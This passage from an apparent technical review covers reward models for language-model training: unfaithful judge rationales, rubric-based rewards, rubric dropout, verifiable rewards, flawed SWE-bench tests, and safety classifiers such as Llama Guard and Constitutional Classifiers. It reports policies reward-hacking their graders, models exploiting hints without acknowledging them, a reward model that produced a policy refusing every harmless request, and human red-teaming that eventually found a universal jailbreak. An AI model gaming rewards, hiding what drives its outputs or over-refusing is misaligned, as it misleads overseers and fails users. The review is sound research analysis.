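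Across all labels, the average shift was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories. The judges mentioned the labels in about 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% for stories. The shifts are net figures, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out, and more verdicts may have changed than the shifts show.

The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its reasons, although the label had almost no effect on its choices. A reader who relied on the rationales would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-235B was racially biased and that Claude-3-Haiku did not favour new stories.

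Preferring a recent answer to a factual question isn't necessarily a mistake, since knowledge changes, but the judges should have said that recency affected their choice. The test format also made good rationales unlikely, because judges that followed it chose an answer before writing a brief reason. These were also older models, not trained to reason at length before judging.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a judge, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a new set of 1,000 summaries. The baseline prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third method, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations, then had to score from those notes alone, without editing them. If the judge follows the instruction, the score depends only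 on the notes, which removes $x$ and $y$ from the second factor of Song and colleagues' formula.

In most of the experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a simpler program. They first saw the labels swapped, gave a verdict, and then saw the correct labels.

| Method | Verdicts changed after the correct labels appeared | Shift towards a padded summary (points) |
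|---|---|---|
| Verdict and short explanation | 76–85% | 4–11 |
| Structured criteria | 76–82% | 9–14 |
| Evidence locked before scoring | 5–22% | 0–2 |

Structured criteria barely reduced the effect of misleading labels. When one summary was padded with redundant text, the structured prompt made the judges more likely to be misled, perhaps because the "completeness" criterion led them to reward length.

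Locking the evidence worked far better, though ties may explain part of the improvement. Without labels, judges using locked evidence sensibly called 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie. But judges with structured criteria called ties in 71% to 84% of cases and still changed most of their verdicts, so ties can't explain all of the improvement. The results cover only summaries and have no confidence intervals.

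Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. This figure is hard to interpret because, under their formula, it would mean that the vectors representing the two explanations' meanings pointed in nearly opposite directions, which is very unusual for texts about the same pair of summaries. They also define a measure for the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the figure may be that share instead.

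### Reasoning models and the place to look

Neither experiment tested judges like those of Liu and colleagues, which write long reasoning before they score. The nearest evidence comes from reasoning models that answer questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints about the user's opinion, the average was 53.9%. One of the twelve models was gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

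A keyword search found the acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts that precede the answers, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. An auditor who reads only a judge's short closing justification may therefore miss an influence mentioned in its reasoning. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because Young reports elsewhere that the overall figure can change by up to 12.9 points depending on how acknowledgments are classified.

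These models are better than the prompted judges at reporting what influenced them, but training can undo that. Young cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, yet the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The second stage of judge training also bases the reward on the final score, regardless of whether the reasoning was honest, so judges could likewise learn to rely on influences they don't report.

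### Checking the answer and understanding the judge

A rationale can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what determined the score. If a judge writes that answer A overlooks two symptoms, a physician can check that claim without knowing whether the symptoms affected the score.

A developer who wants to know what a policy will learn needs to know whether the judge's rationales give the real reasons for its scores. If the judge marked answers down for being short but gave sound medical reasons, a physician reviewing the rationales would approve every one while the policy learned to write longer answers.

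The reverse can happen too. When the gold judge gave the missing essay 9 points, its reasoning included the false assumption behind the score and reported no sign of anything adversarial. That reasoning was quite possibly faithful. Anyone who compared it with the user's request would have spotted the error immediately, but a training run produces far more judgments than people can read.

Developers could have another model read a judge's reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested how well models check reasoning, using 450 correct solutions to mathematical problems. The researchers replaced one step in each with a plausible step that didn't follow. When GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini saw a solution up to a particular step and were asked whether that step followed, they caught 82.7% to 94.7% of the bad steps but also rejected 10.4% to 29.6% of the good ones. When given a whole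 solution, they found the exact bad step in only 55.8% to 68.0% of cases, and they reported errors in 40.4% to 54.9% of the solutions that had none.

The models were worst at detecting omissions. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the average completeness score was still around 3 out of 4. The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment mostly failed by not mentioning what had influenced their verdicts. A rationale that praises a story's imagery may be correct about the imagery, so a second model checking it would find no error, and only swapping the date labels reveals that the date decided the verdict.

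## Rewards built from written criteria and executable checks

A judge that writes free-form reasons also sets the criteria for a good answer. Developers can instead write the criteria in advance, so that the judge only marks which ones an answer meets. If a program can check a criterion, they may not need the judge for it.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI tried this on refusals in 2024. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues, describes how hard it was to convey a detailed safety policy through human comparisons. For messages about self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. One reward model trained on human safety data produced a policy that refused every harmless request in the test set, because too few comparisons showed a refusal as the worse answer. Comparisons on harmless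 requests made up only 1% of that reward model's data.

Their alternative works in four steps:

1. Researchers split the safety policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".
2. A language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition. Its probability of "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1.
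3. Written rules rank the combinations. If the policy ought to refuse, a plain refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above compliance.
4. A weighted sum of the $\phi_i$ is added to the score $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ of an ordinary reward model, here one trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}=R_{\mathrm{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

They fit the weights on pairs in which the rules rank answer $c_a$ above answer $c_b$, using the loss

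$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\mathrm{tot}}(c_b)-R_{\mathrm{tot}}(c_a)\big),$$

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer with forbidden content and 0.5 to a polite refusal. With all weights at zero, the loss is 2.5. If the rules then add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 1.0 from the other answer, the totals are 2.0 and 1.0 and the loss is zero. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

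The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts. The smallest grader they tried marked 44% of propositions correctly, and the largest marked 94% correctly.

Members of the team then compared three policies without knowing which was which. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a low value in either column lowers it.

| Training data for the reward | Answers without forbidden content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 |
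|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rules scored higher on F1 because they caused far fewer needless refusals, but the human labels did better on forbidden content alone. Even the policy with no safety training beat the human-label policy on F1, so a developer who worries more about harmful answers than about refusals could reasonably conclude from this table that the human labels are better. The rules had a smaller lead in an automated evaluation, 94.4 to 91.1, which reused the propositions from training.

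Mu and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour that people can separate into explicit, easily judged propositions. For example, it is easy to judge whether an answer contains an apology, but not whether it gives the right diagnosis.

### A rubric for the patient's question

Later systems use a separate rubric for each prompt. The rubrics that ARGO extracted described an existing reward model, but here the rubric itself defines the reward. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the grader sets $s_k$ to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

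$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a language model writes a rubric for the patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis, without knowing the right one:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (agrees) | Answer B (corrects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a condition and links it to her symptoms | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives clear next steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds warmly to her worry | 2 | 1 | 0 |
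| Is no more confident than the symptoms justify | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A scores 7/11, or 0.64, and B scores 9/11, or 0.82. Without the last criterion, A scores 7/7, or 1.00, and B scores 5/7, or 0.71. Rubrics are easy to read, but a reader has to think of a missing criterion unprompted. A physician who read the shorter rubric might well agree with everything in it.

Real machine-written rubrics have this gap. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests them on questions that the available evidence can't settle, so an honest answer has to say that. In one case, an answer that asserted a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest one. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

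Adding the criterion "gives the correct diagnosis" requires a rubric writer who knows the diagnosis. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verification, reports that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

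Even the full rubric can produce a wrong score. For example, an answer C might agree with the patient but add a token disclaimer. A careful grader would not award it the last criterion, so it would score 0.64, the same as A. A careless grader might mistake the disclaimer for honest doubt and give C a perfect score, ahead of B. A better grader would fix this error because the rubric itself is fine, but no grader can give points for a criterion that the rubric omits.

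### Grader errors grow during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured grader errors and rubric omissions separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The graders were GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement between panel and grader comes from the marking, not the rubric. The panel can make mistakes, but it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other on similar tasks.

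They checked the policy every 25 steps and looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Grader in training | Agreement with panel before training (medical, science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
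|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

Even with 82.9% agreement, reinforcement learning can exploit a grader's errors, because it favours whatever earns credit, and undeserved credit is often easier to earn. Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical marks were undeserved credits. By the end, the panel unanimously judged that about two thirds of the medical policy's newly earned credits were for content missing from its answers. The true rate may be higher, because a credit counts as deserved if even one panel member supports it.

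The two medical policies also diverged on HealthBench. The one trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
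- In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the answer never stated, usually by inferring it from context.
- In 29.4%, the grader accepted something related but different, as a careless grader would accept C's disclaimer.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements would presumably prevent many of the most common type of error for either grader.

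Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so they also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and compared the average log-probability per token that the policy gave those answers with the rubric in view ($\ell^{\mathrm{cond}}$) and without it ($\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}$):

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big(\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}-\ell^{\mathrm{cond}}\big)$$

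If the policy has learned what the rubric requires, it will assign these answers nearly as high a probability without the rubric as with it, and $\Delta$ will be close to zero. Across four runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak grader's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. $\Delta$ can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it only measures progress towards the rubric.

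### Better answers by the rubric, worse answers overall

A larger problem remained even with the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the trained medical policy and the base model, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not.

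On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something or being verifiably correct. During training, the policy's success rate on the first group of criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its rate on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

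A rubric writer can list ten facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. Rubrics written from scratch are therefore likely to repeat this imbalance between the two kinds of criteria. It was milder in the physicians' rubrics for HealthBench, where criteria against misleading answers got 22.5% of the weight.

These criteria correlate with the decline but may not cause it. Each setting also had only one training run, and the panel's agreement with experts was measured on individual criteria, not on overall preferences. However, language models used as judges often favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones. The result also held in all four runs, though overall quality fell much less with the strong grader, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

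Some newer methods change the rubric in response. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training when the policy's errors expose a weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found and questions the use of a weighted sum, because warmth and clear next steps can then make up for false confidence, as in the patient's case.

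Static accuracy again poorly predicts how a reward performs in training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. Non-reasoning judges given rubrics were more accurate, but policies still hacked them.

### Planting a bias in the grader

An ordinary grader has many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which of them a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they know the bias because they put it there. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. Another looks only for a chosen feature and adds a bonus when it finds it:

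$$J_{\mathrm{biased}}=J_{\mathrm{clean}}+0.5\,b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

The experimenters trained the policy on the biased score and monitored the clean one. They tested four features on a medical task and an instruction-following task: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise in the answer. They dated the start of hacking to the step by which both the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature in high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds.

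The policy, which had 4 billion parameters, hacked the reward in six of the eight settings:

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

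The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Features that were more common in good answers were exploited much sooner, probably because ordinary training on the task was already making them more frequent. Biases towards features that good answers tend to have anyway, such as a reassuring tone in medicine, are the hardest to notice, and if this result holds beyond six runs of one small policy, they are also the most urgent to fix.

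Training on the clean score raised the policy from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, sometimes hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could miss the problem. The clean score comes from an ordinary model judge, so any biases that judge already had affect both the clean score and the score with the bonus.

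Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without access to the clean score or the planted bias. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 120 steps in total. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate.

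### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For instance, if "well organised" appeared in thousands of rubrics, a policy could earn those points each time by opening its answer with a tidy summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and computes the reward from the remaining criteria. It removes the same criteria for all answers to a given prompt, so the answers remain comparable.

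Suppose that A leads B on some long rubric only because of the criterion on warmth. Whenever that criterion drops out, the two answers tie and the policy gets no push towards A. An answer that leads on many criteria keeps most of its lead whatever drops out. In symbols, let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's mark on criterion $k$ and the average mark in its group. Its lead is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead has

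$$\text{mean }(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{variance }f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

The factor $1-f$ disappears when GRPO rescales the rewards, so only the variance matters. With a dropout rate of one half, a lead of 4 has a standard deviation of 2 if it comes from one criterion of weight 4, but 1 if it comes from four criteria of weight 1. Noisier signals slow learning, which should hold back single-criterion shortcuts more than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

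They trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold judge marked answers to prompts from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The figures are gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
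|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the peaks, but it slowed the later decline without stopping it. On science, the policy trained with half the criteria dropped lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 for ordinary training. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires a gold judge, and this one cost about 20 times as much as the grader.

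Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most also did worse than the plain rubric, scoring 27.0 on the medical benchmark. This weighting may have concentrated the pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each drops out half the time, all three are absent on only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the requirement on half the steps. This improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

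These results mostly concern the grader's errors. The gold judge also scores against a rubric, so it would miss anything that both the training and benchmark rubrics omit. Dropping criteria also doesn't fix omissions, such as the lack of a criterion about confidence.

### Criteria that a program can check

Some tasks can be checked without a language model. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. In programming, unit tests run the policy's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

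Written criteria and executable checks make rewards considerably easier to verify. Anyone with the answer and the program can rerun an executable check and should get the same verdict, and if a test fails, a developer can read it to see what it required. A model grader's mark on a criterion can also be inspected, but another model may give a different mark, as the 17% disagreement between GPT-4o-mini and the panel shows.

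A program can check only part of most answers, including those to the patient. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes RLR³, a method from Huawei that uses a program for the criteria it can check and a model judge for the rest. The researchers worked on questions about images, and a program could check about 61% of the criteria in their grader's training data. For each of these criteria, a language model first extracts a value from the answer, such as a number or a time, and a program then compares it with the target.

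The extractor never sees the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. In the patient example, it would have to report which condition the chatbot named without knowing the verified one. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because either might solve the problem itself and attribute its own solution to the answer.

RLR³ also divides the criteria into essential and additional ones, and an answer that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward. If the criterion on confidence were essential, answer A would score 0 instead of 0.64, however warm it was.

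Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets. It averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after ordinary RLVR, and 77.7 to 78.2 after RLR³. For both methods, they chose the checkpoint that scored best on those same benchmarks, which inflates the absolute scores more than the difference between the methods.

They then tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. The figures show how often it gave undeserved credit:

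| Type of faulty answer | With program checks (%) | Model judge alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Adversarial | 18.0 | 21.2 |

The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, at 95.0% and 95.3%, so a standard test would not have shown any benefit from the program checks. The benefit was modest even on adversarial answers, and there the version with program checks made more errors on the criteria that a program checked (21.4%) than on those that the judge marked (13.7%). The program's final comparison is exact, but a language model supplies the value to compare, and an answer can mislead that model.

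### What a passed test establishes

Even a check that uses no language model can test the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software, which OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of expert engineers. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. It passes if the fix succeeds on hidden tests, which come from the original developers' fix.

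OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Because the audit covered only these harder problems, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed.

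These flaws mostly make the tests reject correct work. Used as a training reward, such tests would penalise good solutions and favour a policy that happened to have memorised the hidden details. Some models had done so. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description omitted, and the model's reasoning recalled it from the software's release notes, so its pass on that problem is partly evidence of memory.

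Tests can also accept unfinished work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tasks have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. An agent-assisted review found this problem in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers found it in 9.4%. Both looked only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so more tasks may have the problem.

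Such gaps matter more in training than in a benchmark, because an incomplete fix that passes the checks gets full reward, which trains the policy to produce more like it. Proof checkers are stricter, but they certify only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the original problem.

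## Safety classifiers fine-tuned from language models

A unit test can't determine whether a message asks for help with a crime, so developers fine-tune language models as classifiers to enforce safety policies. The three main methods differ in who or what applies the written policy. People can apply it when they label training examples, a language model can apply it when it writes the examples, or the classifier can read it before each classification.

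### Labelled examples and a fixed list of harms

Many open safety classifiers follow the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they built the first version:

1. They took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had a Llama model answer them, sometimes cooperating and sometimes refusing.
2. Meta's red team, whose job is to look for harmful behaviour, labelled every prompt and answer as safe or unsafe. Unsafe ones also got one of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, or criminal planning.
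3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled examples. It learned to write "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for the violated categories.

The classifier's score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word. This score has a fixed scale, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, so an operator can block everything that scores above a chosen threshold.

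Readers can inspect the category descriptions and, if the developer publishes them, the labels. They can also see how few examples some categories have. The dataset has 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, which leaves about 67 for training. Later classifiers use far more data. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers.

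Suppose a health service wants its classifier to flag answer A, which agrees with the patient's wrong diagnosis. None of Llama Guard's six categories covers this harm. Llama Guard 4's longer list, as *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces it, has a rule against professional medical advice, but answer B breaks that rule at least as clearly as A does. The health service would have to collect examples of the new harm, have people label them and retrain the classifier.

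Operators can remove or add categories in Llama Guard by editing its input, which includes the category descriptions, although the model may not understand a new category. Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow these descriptions by deleting categories from the input at random. In some examples, they deleted the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". *SingGuard* (2026) extends the idea to a built-in list of more than 80 risk types that operators can narrow, expand or replace. A model trained under one policy can still perform worse under another. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), image classifiers trained at either extreme of five policy levels did much worse at the other levels.

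### A constitution and synthetic examples

Anthropic replaced most of the human labelling with a constitution, a list of written rules about permitted and restricted content. One constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turn such rules into a classifier in five steps:

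1. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes requests in every category, permitted and restricted, and answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
2. The researchers vary these examples, for instance by translating and paraphrasing them.
3. A language model generates further jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards.
4. The researchers add harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.
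5. They fine-tune two classifiers on the result, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

The output classifier has to stop an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, a linear head estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete text will be harmful. The loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}(y,p_t).$$

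The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which acts as a regulariser. The second is $-\ln p_t$ at each token if the text is harmful ($y=1$) and $-\ln(1-p_t)$ if it is harmless.

At first, $p_t$ is the head's estimate at token $t$. Over the first three quarters of training, it gradually becomes the running maximum, the highest estimate so far. Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. In use, the classifier would stop the answer at the second token, before the estimate fell to 0.2. With the running maximum, the loss at the third token is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20, instead of $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22, so training penalises the false alarm more heavily. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the token with the highest estimate would get a gradient.

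When the policy changes, developers edit the constitution, regenerate the training examples and retrain the classifier. The health service could restrict "confirming a diagnosis that the symptoms contradict" and permit "suggesting a different diagnosis" without relabelling examples by hand.

A constitution documents what the developers wanted the classifier to learn, but the classifier learns from examples that another model wrote based on its interpretation of the rules. If that model happened to write the restricted answers in a confident tone and the permitted ones in a cautious tone, the classifier could learn to detect confidence, and nobody would discover this by reading the constitution. Sharma and colleagues report one sign that the learned boundary can be too broad. Their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic,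 although the constitution explicitly permits several kinds of ordinary chemistry.

### Human red-teaming and automated tests

The best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers come from two different systems:

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Who attacked it | People, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | A set of machine-generated prompts |
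| Outcome | No jailbreak worked on all ten questions | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals of user traffic | About 44% of all traffic | Up 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra compute | High | 23.7% |

In the human test, 183 active participants tried to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The prize was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on nearly every question. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a way to get all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. No participant got more than six answers in full detail, even when Sharma and colleagues combined all of that person's reports. One report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it had succeeded because of an error in the deployment software. However, the system refused 44% of its traffic, which makes it impractical, and some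 of its robustness must come from refusing so much.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is much less useful to an attacker who needs many answers in sequence. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Assuming independence favors the defender, since an approach that works on one question will often work on the next.

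The 4.4% comes from a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research. The 86% is the success rate against the same Claude model without classifiers. It is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant.

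Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded system for a week in February 2025. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four of the 339 participants had done so by the end, and Anthropic judged one of their approaches to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, which real attackers would lack, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, the automated test had found no single technique that got all of its questions answered. A success rate averaged over a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of whether a determined person can find one approach that works everywhere. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) describes a more efficient successor that adds probes and runs classifiers in two stages.

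### How many flags are right

The later system's classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that got past Claude itself. That does not mean that 95% of flagged requests are harmful, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 10 million requests:

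- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags about 10,000 of them.

Only 95 of about 10,095 flags are right, or roughly 1 in 100. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}.$$

Perfect recall would raise this share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.7%. The table applies the same base rate and recall to rates from Anthropic's tests, treating each as if it consisted entirely of false positives:

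| False-positive rate | Where it comes from | True flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The example above | 1 in 106 |
| 0.38% | Later system, chemical weapons only | 1 in 401 |
| 1.74% | Later method, with the prototype's broader constitution | 1 in about 1,830 |
| 44% | Prototype | 1 in about 46,000 |

When unsafe requests are rare enough, even a request that the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe is probably safe. Nearly half of Llama Guard's training prompts were unsafe. If its probabilities were perfectly calibrated to that mixture, a request with a score of 99% would have only about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe in a deployment where one request in 100,000 is unsafe.

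Whether this many false flags is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. A wrongly blocked answer is an annoyance, and 10,000 of them among 10 million requests may be acceptable if the classifier also stops 95 dangerous requests. Suspending an account after one flag would punish over a hundred innocent users for each guilty one. If a person reviewed every flag at two minutes each, finding the 95 would take about 336 hours. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who set off the classifiers repeatedly. Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag, although a chemistry teacher might also trigger them.

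### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier trained on labeled examples has to infer the policy behind the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, instead take a written policy and a text as input, reason about how the policy applies, and classify the text.

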